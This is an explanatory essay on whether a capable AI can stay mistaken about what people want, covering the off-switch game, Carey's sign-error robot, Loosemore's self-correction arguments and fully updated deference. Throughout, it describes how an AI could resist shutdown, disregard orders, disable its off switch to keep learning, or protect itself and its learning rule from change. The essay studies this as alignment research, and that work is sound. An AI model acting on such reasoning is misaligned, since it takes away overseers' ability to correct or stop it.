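# Can a highly capable AI system hold mistaken beliefs? Errors in code and training, and what they mean for alignment

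## What belief and capability mean here, and how uncertainty about goals is meant to help

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. One old difficulty is that nobody can write down everything people want, so a goal that designers give a machine will probably leave something out. The machine also has a reason to resist repair, because it cannot achieve its current goal once someone changes that goal or turns the machine off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, works with colleagues on a way around this. Designers set the machine to pursue whatever people want, but leave it uncertain about what that is. People's words and actions then become evidence about the goal, and someone reaching for the off switch is fairly good evidence that the current plan is bad. A convenient name for this design is utility uncertainty,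 where a utility is a number for how good an outcome is.

Critics point out that the machine interprets this evidence using rules that people wrote. A bug in those rules, or a starting assumption that leaves out the truth, might make the machine sure of something false about what people want. A person reaching for the off switch would then give it no reason to stop. The question is whether a highly capable system can be wrong about something so basic, and stay wrong.

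*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected that the critics' example needed a machine that was completely certain of a terrible goal, which was possible only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. Yudkowsky answered that the trouble begins well before certainty. A machine stops asking once it expects the drawbacks of further questions to outweigh the benefits, and he expected its average estimate at that point to be far from what people value, under any learning rule anyone now knows how to state. He added that if a designer left out one line of code, the machine would not let the designer add it later. The post's writer did not judge between them, but said the crux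 was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human wants that nobody could correct.

### Capability and belief

Capability is how well a system achieves results across tasks, whatever its goals. A belief is something the system treats as true when it predicts and acts. *Are language models rational?* (2024) takes truth as the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective. Below, a "mistaken" belief is a false one.

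Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that true beliefs help a system at its tasks whether it aims to inform people or to deceive them. So we have reason to expect a capable system to have many true beliefs, but much less reason to expect it to have any particular one. A navigation program can route drivers well across a country even if its map is missing one bridge, and nobody will notice until someone needs to cross the river there.

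Some programs store their beliefs as explicit probabilities, such as 0.6 for rain tomorrow. Anyone with access to the code can look up the number and compute the choice that follows from it. The theory of utility uncertainty concerns agents of this kind. A language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, does not store its beliefs this way. Its belief might be the answer it gives when asked, the assumption that its decisions are consistent with, or the information in its internal states. These can differ. For example, a model may say that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of kidney disease, then decline to order a test that would be worthwhile at 20 per cent.

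Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well models' statements agree with their decisions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case had 16 prompts, three asking for a probability in some form and thirteen for a decision. They then fitted one hidden number per case and checked whether the number inferred from the probabilities predicted the decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, the inferred number ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance gives 50. In the best of them, one plainly stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive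 power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models gave different decisions when the same choice was framed as a bet.

So a strong model's stated beliefs are a decent guide to what it will act on, at least for single yes-or-no decisions, which are all the experiment covered. This agreement doesn't show that the beliefs are true, because a model that states a false belief and acts on it faithfully scores as well as a model that is right. The beliefs were also less stable than the word "belief" suggests. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder tested for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first.

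To find out what a model's internal states represent, researchers use probes, small separate programs that read the model's activations and predict whether it treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein had shown in earlier work that probes can easily mislead. Another research group's probes scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it, so that answers get worse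 when someone tampers with it. Information that the model stores but doesn't use fails this last condition, and *Are language models rational?* points out that a person may learn a fact from a model that doesn't itself know it.

A change of belief also doesn't have to show up in capability. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models that learned in training to believe themselves worthless with models that learned to believe themselves worthy. In Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, the "worthless" version was 6.9 percentage points less likely to state a need of its own. Accuracy on factual questions differed by at most 2.5 points between models with negative and positive beliefs, so the factual scores alone would have given little sign of what had changed. Belief and capability were less clearly separate in Qwen3-8B, where negative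 beliefs lowered factual accuracy by 1.5 to 5.5 points and one of the behavioural measures moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

### Learning what someone wants

Suppose a household robot makes a morning drink for a guest. It tries to score highly on its reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes that gives 1 for the drink the guest wants and −1 for any other. Most earlier visitors took coffee, so the robot starts with probabilities of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, which are its prior. The guest then reaches for the tea caddy. To learn from this, the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how people's words and actions relate to what they want. It assumes that nine in ten people who want tea would reach for the caddy, and one in ten who want coffee. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each prior probability by the matching figure, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27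 for tea and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for coffee, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated probability of tea, called the posterior, is 0.79, so the robot makes tea.

Misspecification is an error in the assumptions with which this learning starts. For example, the guest may want cocoa, which is not on the robot's list. Cocoa then has a prior of zero, which stays zero however many times it is multiplied. Or a programmer may have swapped the two figures in the human model. In that case, even though the robot does the arithmetic correctly, the reach for the tea caddy raises the probability of coffee from 0.7 to 0.95, and a second reach raises it further.

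People who call a machine mistaken may mean any of three faults, which have different remedies. A robot may believe that the caddy contains tea when someone has filled it with coffee. This is a false belief about the world, and looking inside the caddy corrects it. The robot may also believe that the guest wants coffee when she wants tea, which is a false belief about what people want. The only evidence about that is what the guest says and does, and the robot interprets it through its human model, which may itself be the source of the error. Or the reward function may score cups of coffee served. The robot then pours coffee even though it knows the guest wants tea, and it has no false belief for evidence to correct.

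*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a general description of this case, in which an agent has true beliefs but the wrong goal. An agent that maximises one utility function may learn that its programmers meant to give it another. By default it still has a reason to stop them from replacing the function, because the replacement rates poorly by the function it has now. Utility uncertainty can be read as an attempt to turn wrong goals into false beliefs about what people want, which evidence can at least in principle correct. The drawback is that such a belief then guides the machine's actions just as a goal would.

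### The off-switch game

The formal model of utility uncertainty is the assistance game, which older papers call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. A human and a machine share one utility function and only the human knows it, so the machine has to learn it by watching her and interacting with her, as *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cut this down to a single decision about a single plan. The plan has some utility U for the human. The machine does not know U and has only a probability distribution over it. It moves first, with three choices:

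1. It acts at once and bypasses the human, which yields U.
2. It switches itself off, which yields 0.
3. It proposes the plan and waits. The human either lets the plan go ahead, which yields U, or presses the off switch, which yields 0.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human is rational, meaning she allows good plans and stops bad ones.

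| Machine's choice | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting wins because the human removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. Nothing hangs on these particular numbers. With a rational human, waiting yields the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. Its expected value is therefore E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by probability. Without her the machine must choose before it finds out, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Now max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0:

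E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is strictly larger whenever the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to the standard theorem of decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here, the machine learns from the human's choice whether U is above or below zero.

This works only if the use of the switch depends on U. If lightning turned the machine off half the time, regardless of the plan, waiting would yield half of 2, so the machine would do better to act.

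In the example, the incentive to wait is the gap between 6 for waiting and 2 for acting, and it shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. With probability 0.99 on +10, acting yields 9.8 and waiting 9.9. At probability 1 the gap is zero, so the machine is indifferent between asking the human and acting without asking her. Making the machine as uncertain as possible does not solve this, because a machine with no idea of what people want cannot pick out a useful plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the value of the game was highest when the machine's uncertainty was exactly as large as its evidence warranted.

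### What the result assumes

The expectation that the machine will accept correction depends on it having a correct prior over what the human wants and a correct model of the human. It also assumes a single round of play and no penalty for asking the human for feedback. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that with several rounds, or with a penalty for asking, the machine may not always stop for the human. The prior and the human model matter more for the question of mistaken beliefs, because they are where a bug would be.

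Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also relaxed the assumption of a rational human. They mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The sum in the table can be redone for a fallible human. If she judges the plan correctly with probability q, whether it is good or bad, waiting yields 6q − 4(1 − q), or 10q − 4. This is more than the 2 from acting without waiting only if q is above 0.6. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as they are here, the machine gains by waiting only if the human's probability of judging correctly is higher than the machine's confidence in its own best guess.

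A wrong prior can lead the machine in this game to act without letting the human decide. If the human is perfectly rational, a machine that badly overrates its plan still waits, because with any doubt at all, waiting has the higher expected value. But suppose the human is right 95 per cent of the time, and the machine knows this but assigns a probability of 0.99 to its plan being good when it should assign 0.6. It calculates an expected value of 9.4 for waiting and 9.8 for acting, so it acts. The machine has reasoned correctly from its prior, but at the correct probability, the expected value is 5.5 for waiting and only 2 for acting.

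A wrong model of the human can do the same. A commenter under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that irrational humans are mostly harmless if the machine knows exactly how they are irrational. Another comment describes a machine convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the machine may conclude that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes and bring vanilla. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) then built a game in which a sign error in the reward function removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown instruction.

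### Corrigibility

The property that all this is after has a name, which Soares and colleagues gave it. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

1. It at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least to tell the programmers.
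4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The off-switch game models a small part of this. In the game, the machine cannot deceive the human or build a successor. The human can refuse a plan, but she cannot edit the machine's prior or its model of her.

Soares and colleagues had raised that gap a year before the game appeared. They wrote that an agent unsure of its utility function would still resist correction of mistakes in the rule it uses to work out what to do. In their example, which they call overly simple, programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. They expect that if anything alarming happens, they can say how dissatisfied they are. The agent starts to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop the drugging. It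 is unsure which drug to give and will accept evidence on that, but it treats the rule, where the programmers made their mistake, as settled.

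## The view that a capable system will correct its own mistakes

Some researchers think a system is unlikely to be both extremely capable and badly mistaken, because the abilities that would make it dangerous would also let it find and remove its errors. An agent that can work out which drug satisfies people most, and can stop anyone from turning it off, must have learned a great deal about chemistry, medicine and human behaviour. These researchers think it would also have learned that its programmers never wanted anyone drugged.

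### Mistakes that show up in results

A system gets results by predicting what its actions will do, and a false belief makes some of those predictions wrong. If it has the wrong idea of how a protein folds, for example, the medicines it designs will fail. Its developers will see the failures, and the system can learn from them. Someone who holds this view can add that the system also has to predict people. A system that negotiates contracts or runs a hospital ward needs to know what people will accept and refuse, and it will do worse at the job if it misjudges them. More of a system's beliefs get tested in this way as its range of tasks widens.

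*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Richard Loosemore, 2014) quotes an early version of the argument, which Bill Hibbard made in response to a scenario by Yudkowsky. In the scenario, an AI measures happiness with a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network classifies them as smiles. Hibbard replied that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet unable to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face.

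Alan Bundy (2016) takes a related position in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*. He thinks the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these machines threaten individual people but not humanity as a whole. So he accepts that mistaken machines can do harm, but expects their limitations to keep the harm local.

Results push an AI to correct its false beliefs, but only the ones that affect results. Hibbard's reply also assumes that the AI believes whatever the network outputs. An AI could tell smileys and people apart even if the network that scores its plans gave both the same score.

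### Russell's argument from a weak prior

Russell gives a more exact version of the view for machines with utility uncertainty. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, he describes a machine that starts with a weak prior over utility functions, P₀(U), which spreads probability widely so that evidence can shift it easily. As the machine observes people, it updates this to P_t(U) at time t, and the distribution gradually converges. If the machine could learn nothing more, it could simply choose whatever has the highest average utility under P_t. While it can still learn, it will generally act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

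Russell's critics gave the example of a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour but not about the paperclips, so when people object, it learns only about colours. Russell answered that this machine has completely certain and completely wrong knowledge, which "should never happen". The machine could only end up this way if it started with a prior of zero on every other goal. In his view, the example only repeats the familiar point that a machine certain of its fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

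The difference between a tiny probability and zero is easy to see with the drinks robot. Suppose its designers put cocoa on the list after all, but with a prior of only one in a million. The guest does want cocoa, and every morning she ignores her tea and looks in the cupboard for the cocoa tin. According to the robot's human model, this is ten times likelier if she wants cocoa than if she wants something else. Each morning therefore multiplies the odds on cocoa by ten:

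| Mornings observed | Odds that she wants cocoa (rounded) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |

Even if the designers had given cocoa a prior probability of one in a billion, the robot would need only three more mornings to reach even odds. Weaker evidence would delay it more. If each observation were only twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under the alternative, the robot would need 20 of them to get from one in a million to even odds, and if each were only 1.1 times as likely, it would need 145. The observations also have to be independent. If the guest looks for cocoa every morning because her grandson once asked for some, nine mornings provide little more evidence than one.

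In this example, the robot serves the wrong drink for most of a week before it finds out. The delay hardly matters with drinks, but a machine needs the evidence before it takes an irreversible action. Russell expects the machine's caution to give it time to get that evidence. But a machine with a prior of one in a million on the truth starts out almost certain of something else, and in the off-switch game the incentive to wait shrinks as certainty grows. His argument therefore needs a prior that gives the truth some probability above zero and is also weak enough that the machine still has reason to ask while it is wrong.

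The critics also objected that the machine could refuse to be switched off and keep gathering information until it had what it needed. Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as the plan in the off-switch game. He sees no problem with the machine carrying on if that plan is guaranteed to be harmless. But if it might cause harm, perhaps because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the machine can't be sure that the human would allow it, so it has a reason to let her decide.

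Russell also defended the idea of learning what people want against the objection that it only moves the difficulty from writing down people's values to writing the rules for finding them out. He compared this with finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but a programmer can write a square-root algorithm and prove that it is correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would almost certainly be simpler than the values themselves, but doubted that anyone knows one. However, anyone can check a proposed square root by multiplying it by itself, and there is no similar test for a machine's conclusions about what people want.

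### A goal that is 0.1 per cent off

Russell allows that the machine may end up slightly wrong. Suppose its prior leaves out people's true utility function, U\*, but includes U′, which differs from it by 0.1 per cent. If the machine maximises U′, he says, people still get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they would have got if it had maximised U\*. That is probably far more than they would achieve by their own efforts.

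A short calculation shows when this holds. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and suppose that U′ and U\* never differ by more than ε for any outcome. The machine picks x′, the best outcome according to U′, when the outcome people would most want is x\*. Then:

U\*(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x\*) − ε ≥ U\*(x\*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because x′ scores at least as high as x\* on U′. If ε is 0.0005, people lose at most 0.001, which is 0.1 per cent of their best outcome if that outcome is worth 1.

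This only works if the two functions are close for every outcome, including outcomes nobody has seen. If a goal covers 999 of the 1,000 things people care about but omits breathable air, the two functions are very far apart for any outcome without air. A machine maximising the other 999 would have no reason to avoid those outcomes, and might choose one for a small gain. So Russell's claim is correct for an error that is small everywhere, but it doesn't cover omissions, the kind of error that utility uncertainty was meant to deal with.

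### Can a machine know that its goal is a mistake and pursue it anyway?

Russell's machine corrects itself because its designers made it learn what people want. Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would correct itself even if its designers had got the goal wrong. His main example comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on a dopamine drip.

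Loosemore thinks stories like this depend on an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, once the machine has reached a conclusion, it can't consider the possibility that its own reasoning went wrong, whatever the evidence. But a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts match the world only loosely and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that it has to cut its searches short, and that its conclusions can depend on where it stopped. If its engineers told it that the dopamine plan was the result of a design error, it would have every reason to believe them, yet the story requires it to go ahead. Loosemore finds it incredible that a coherent intelligence could know it is fallible and act as though it were infallible. He says a machine wouldn't need human values to see the contradiction.

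Rob Bensinger, who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. He answered that a machine may know in detail what its programmers meant, but nothing in the utility function they actually wrote gives it a reason to pursue that instead.

Bensinger also pointed out that programmers have to write the first version of the system, which he calls the seed, before anyone has a full theory of human values. The superintelligence that grows out of the seed might understand those values perfectly, but by then it is too late for it to help write the seed. The programmers could instruct the seed to adopt better values once it is clever enough, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, with some test for which values are better, and they could get the test wrong.

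A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argued, in terms of Loosemore's doctrine, that a machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still not treat its goal as something that could be mistaken. Suppose its goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a state found in its training data. It can be unsure how to do that, or how close it has come, without considering whether it should do it at all.

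Bensinger's reply seems right for a machine with a fixed goal. The robot that scores cups of coffee served can know that the guest wants tea, and this doesn't contradict its goal. Loosemore's argument is stronger for a machine with utility uncertainty, because its goal is whatever people want, and the engineers' protest is evidence about that. But the machine will treat the protest as evidence only if its human model implies that it is. If the mistake is in the human model, Bensinger's point applies again, because the machine may know that its programmers intended a different model and still interpret them using the one they gave it.

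Developers can also add a training step that uses a system's understanding to change its aims. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and further training makes it more likely to give answers like the revised ones. This is roughly the self-correction Loosemore had in mind. It happens because people wrote the principles and set up the training, and a mistake in either would affect the result.

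### Loosemore's rejoinder

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, Loosemore asks how a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine drip could have become superintelligent. He says it probably ignored evidence in the same way throughout its development, in which case it would never have become clever enough to threaten anyone. In a comment, he wrote that he was owed an explanation of how this particular AI had become so clever despite this.

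Elsewhere in the discussion, he described a gardening machine that has to pick strawberries and whose planning system concludes that it must use a flamethrower. The machine knows that the strawberries will reach the kitchen burnt, and it can hear people shouting at it to stop. Loosemore is surely right that a machine that went ahead would be broken, and that it would have failed many times before anyone called it superintelligent. But burning the strawberries fails by the machine's own standard, since its job was to deliver strawberries, whereas the dopamine drip succeeds by the standard of a machine that measures pleasure by brain chemistry. That second machine could have done well at every earlier task, and each success would have made it look more competent.

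Loosemore expects a faulty goal to spoil a machine's other work because he doesn't think an intelligent machine will keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking. He contrasts logic-based designs, which have explicit statements and an explicit utility function, with what he calls swarm relaxation. In such a system, many simple elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once, and no single line of code determines the goal. He predicts that a logic-based machine would notice the flaw in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system. So far, he has been right to doubt that logic engines would lead to general intelligence, and the neural networks behind today's most capable systems are closer to his alternative. But developers still train these networks towards a target they specify. The program that calculates the reward is outside the network, so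 a bug in that program could remain even if the network learned everything about it.

He also wants machines to have checking code, which would compare each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they always approved. Loosemore replied that a machine required to check before acting would have to check before rewiring anyone, and that designers could easily rank checking above efficiency. This is a good answer as long as the checking code, which the programmers also have to write, treats the rewiring as an action that needs approval.

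### What self-correction needs

A system can correct a mistake only if the mistake leads to a result that the system detects and counts as bad. Errors about physics usually do, because bridges fall down and medicines fail. An error about what people want may harm only the people. For example, the drinks robot with swapped figures in its human model takes each reach for the tea caddy as a sign that the guest wants coffee, so it has no bad result to learn from. The guest might tell the manufacturer about the problem, but then the correction comes from outside, and the robot has to allow it.

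The truth also has to be among the system's hypotheses, which is why Russell emphasizes the prior so heavily. A designer who forgot about cocoa can't assign it even a low probability, so the designer has to give the robot a way to consider drinks that nobody listed. Theorems that guarantee convergence on the truth generally assume that someone has done this.

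## The view that one coding error can leave a capable system permanently wrong

Other researchers think a system can reason and plan flawlessly and still be wrong about what people want, because the error may be in an assumption it reasons from. Carey built a small game to show this. The system in the game is unsure what the human wants, starts with the right probabilities and learns from her orders, much as Russell recommends. But in one case out of ten, its reward function has a plus sign where there should be a minus.

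### A plus sign in place of a minus

Carey leaves the actions abstract, but they could be those of a building robot that can either demolish an old wall or repaint it. Repainting is worth 1 to the owner. The value of demolition depends on her taste, which Carey writes as θ (theta). Demolition is worth 2 to an owner with θ = 0, who would like a bigger room, and −50 to an owner with θ = 1, who loves the wall. The formula 2 − 52θ gives both values. The two kinds of owner are equally common, and the robot knows this. The owner gives an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it. It assumes that she gives the best order more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random.

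A robot with the correct formula behaves well. Without an order, it rates demolition at −24, the average of 2 and −50, so it repaints. If the owner orders demolition, the probability that she loves the wall falls from one half to less than 0.5 per cent. The robot then rates demolition above 1.74, so it obeys. If she orders repainting, it repaints.

The faulty robot uses 2 + 52θ, so it rates demolition at 2 for one kind of owner and 54 for the other. Both are more than 1, so it demolishes the wall whatever she says. Her orders don't teach it anything about θ, because according to its formula neither kind of owner has any reason to ask for repainting. It treats the request as a slip that either might have made. If someone convinced it that this owner has θ = 1, it would rate demolition even higher.

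The probabilities that Carey gives for the four cases lead to this sum, assuming that the owner always gives the right order:

| Robot's formula | Owner | Probability | True value of the result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | θ = 0 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Correct | θ = 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Sign error | θ = 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Sign error | θ = 1 | 0.05 | −50 | −2.50 |
| **Total** | | 1.00 | | **−1.05** |

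No owner can do better than −1.05, because the orders are perfect. Carey doesn't calculate this total, but he shows that it is negative by noting that the last case contributes −2.5 and that no case can earn more than 2. The owner could expect 1.5 if the formula were always correct, and would get 0 with no robot.

### Why a shutdown option changes nothing

Suppose the robot must fetch its tools before it can demolish anything, and the owner can tell it to shut down while it is fetching them. Shutting down is worth 0. In this version of the game, the robot decides for itself whether to obey, as the machine does in the off-switch game.

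The faulty robot compares 0 with at least 2 and carries on. It again learns nothing from the instruction, because its formula implies that no sensible owner would shut it down at this point. The correct robot would obey, but it only goes for its tools if the owner has ordered demolition, so the option doesn't improve its results either. The total is still −1.05.

Russell could reply that the designers should also have made the robot unsure about the sign. This would work surprisingly well in Carey's game. Suppose the owner gives the wrong order once in 200 times. If the faulty robot assigns a probability of just over half a per cent to its formula having the wrong sign, a single order to repaint is enough to stop the demolition, because the owner would be far more likely to give that order if the plus sign were wrong than if it were right.

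But the designers would have to think of building in doubt about the sign, and about everything else that might be wrong. Carey argues that a system can't feasibly reason about all possible worlds and value functions, so its programmers will use shortcuts. Those shortcuts need to be free of bugs and to leave room for the system to learn whatever turns out to matter later. The doubt about the sign is also code, as is the rule the robot uses to interpret an order, so either could contain a bug.

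### The same loss from a wrong prior

The sign error is a mistake in the reward function, so the robot could have true beliefs about θ and still demolish the wall. Carey says that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification", but he doesn't give the modified version. It is worth writing out because a wrong prior is more clearly a mistaken belief.

Every robot now has the correct formula, 2 − 52θ, but in one case out of ten a programmer has set the prior probability of θ = 1 to zero. A robot with this error is sure that every owner would like a bigger room, so it rates demolition at 2. It dismisses an order to repaint as a slip, and would dismiss a later order to shut down in the same way, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. It demolishes the wall in the same 5 per cent of cases where doing so has a value of −50, so the total is again −1.05.

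The result changes if the prior is tiny instead of zero. Suppose a robot gives θ = 1 a probability of one in a million, and its owner makes mistakes as often as Carey allows. An order to repaint raises the probability to about 0.02 per cent. The expected value of demolition is still 1.99, so the robot goes to fetch its tools. The instruction to shut down then raises the probability to nearly 6 per cent and lowers the expected value of demolition to about −0.9, so the robot stops. The shutdown option saves the wall because it gives the owner a second chance to provide evidence.

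This supports Russell's emphasis on never giving the truth a probability of zero, but it also shows that his remedy covers only one of the two errors. The robot with the plus sign had the right prior over θ, and more evidence about θ would not have helped it.

### The guarantee that fails

Carey's results don't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that such errors are absent. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and may disobey it. They proved that a robot acting on its average estimate of what the human wants does at least as well, on average, as a robot that always obeys. But the proof requires a correct posterior. If the posterior is wrong, it follows only that the robot expects to do at least as well. The faulty building robot also expects to gain by disobeying, but it loses 50. Hadfield-Menell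 and colleagues make a similar assumption for the off-switch game, where the machine's initial belief about the plan's value is the distribution from which the game draws that value.

Russell co-wrote both papers, and both acknowledge the problem. Milli and colleagues write that a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be incorrect. They ran simulations in which the human cared about several features of each action and the robot's model had too few or too many of them. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still learned what the human wanted. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

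They also tried to make the robot detect its own error. It obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model would have led it to do the same. If the match is poor, it concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others. This is a modest working example of the self-correction that the optimists expect.

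Carey replied with an example of a robot that passes the test and is still wrong. Suppose the robot can't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad, and has a single label for both. The human orders the good action ten times. The robot records ten orders for "the action", finds that its model predicted all of them, and starts to act on its own. Whenever it chooses "the action", it performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, it will never obey that instruction again. The test uses the robot's own description of what happened, so it can't detect a mistake in that description.

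### Fully updated deference

Carey's robots contain an error from the start. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a further argument that applies even to a machine that starts out very unsure and learns efficiently. They argue that the machine defers to people because it still has something to learn from them, and that it loses this reason once it has learned everything it can. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

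Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, makes the argument using a machine that considers three possible goals. Suppose, for example, that a machine manages a valley and thinks people want a reservoir, a forest or farmland there. It starts building a reservoir, and people try to switch it off. It concludes that they want either a forest or farmland, and that the two are equally likely. The figures below are invented and assume that people know which they want but are worse than the machine at producing it.

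| Machine's choice | People want forest | People want farmland | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant only forest | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Plant half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shut down and let people do it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which, then do it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the last row, shutting down is the machine's best option. This is the reasoning behind utility uncertainty, and it doesn't require people to be very good at planting. But the option in the last row is much better than shutting down, even if finding out takes some time and effort. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the human's use of the switch is the only source of information. They conceded that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

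This may not be bad for the people in the valley. If they want a forest, they get one worth 100 instead of 60. A commenter under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that the problem in the fully updated case comes from a wrong prior or a wrong model of the human, and the example supports this. Suppose people want a marsh for the birds, which isn't on the machine's list. If the machine stays on until it has learned everything, it will produce a perfectly planned forest or farm that nobody asked for. If it had shut down, people could have made the marsh themselves.

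The opiate and stimulant example from Soares and colleagues has the same structure. If people resist one drug, the machine switches to the other, but it cannot learn that people want it to stop drugging them.

Arbital argues that any uncertainty left after the machine has studied everything available won't make it defer either. If no further evidence can distinguish forest from farmland, the machine averages over the two and picks whatever scores best on that average. From then on it behaves like a machine with one fixed goal.

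Designers might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. Arbital objects that the machine was willing to shut down only because it believed that people would act on the right goal. It has no reason to leave the valley to them unless their actions reveal something about the goal, and in that case it can learn by watching.

### When asking stops being worthwhile

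As Yudkowsky told Russell, a machine stops asking for more information when the benefit no longer outweighs the drawbacks of getting it, which can happen long before the machine is certain.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example of how early this can be. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she would like it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5, because Alice can refuse if she would dislike the hotel. The gain is only 0.5 because the bookings she would refuse are only mildly bad. If the time and annoyance of being asked outweigh that gain for Alice, Rob books without asking, even though there is a one in ten chance that she would have refused.

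A bad connection can have the same effect. Neth points out that the off-switch result assumes the machine receives the human's answer correctly. If Rob mistakes a yes for a no, or the reverse, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, asking is worth less than 40, and Rob does better to book without asking. This happens even though Rob's prior is sound and Alice is perfectly rational.

Yudkowsky added that a machine can foresee when it will stop asking for advice. Suppose the machine in the valley expects to know what to plant within a year and to need no more advice after that. It will never reach that point if someone shuts it down today, so it has a reason to protect itself now, while it is still unsure and asking questions. An observer who saw how much it asked might think it was safe to leave running.

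The machine has a similar reason to resist changes to its learning rule. A different rule would lead it to a different final goal, and it judges that goal by the rule it has now. Yudkowsky's warning about the missing line of code rests on this reasoning. He accepted that a perfect learning rule would produce a machine that did what people wanted. He said that even this machine wouldn't let anyone switch it off, but no one would need to. He objected to relying on the off switch as protection against an imperfect rule.

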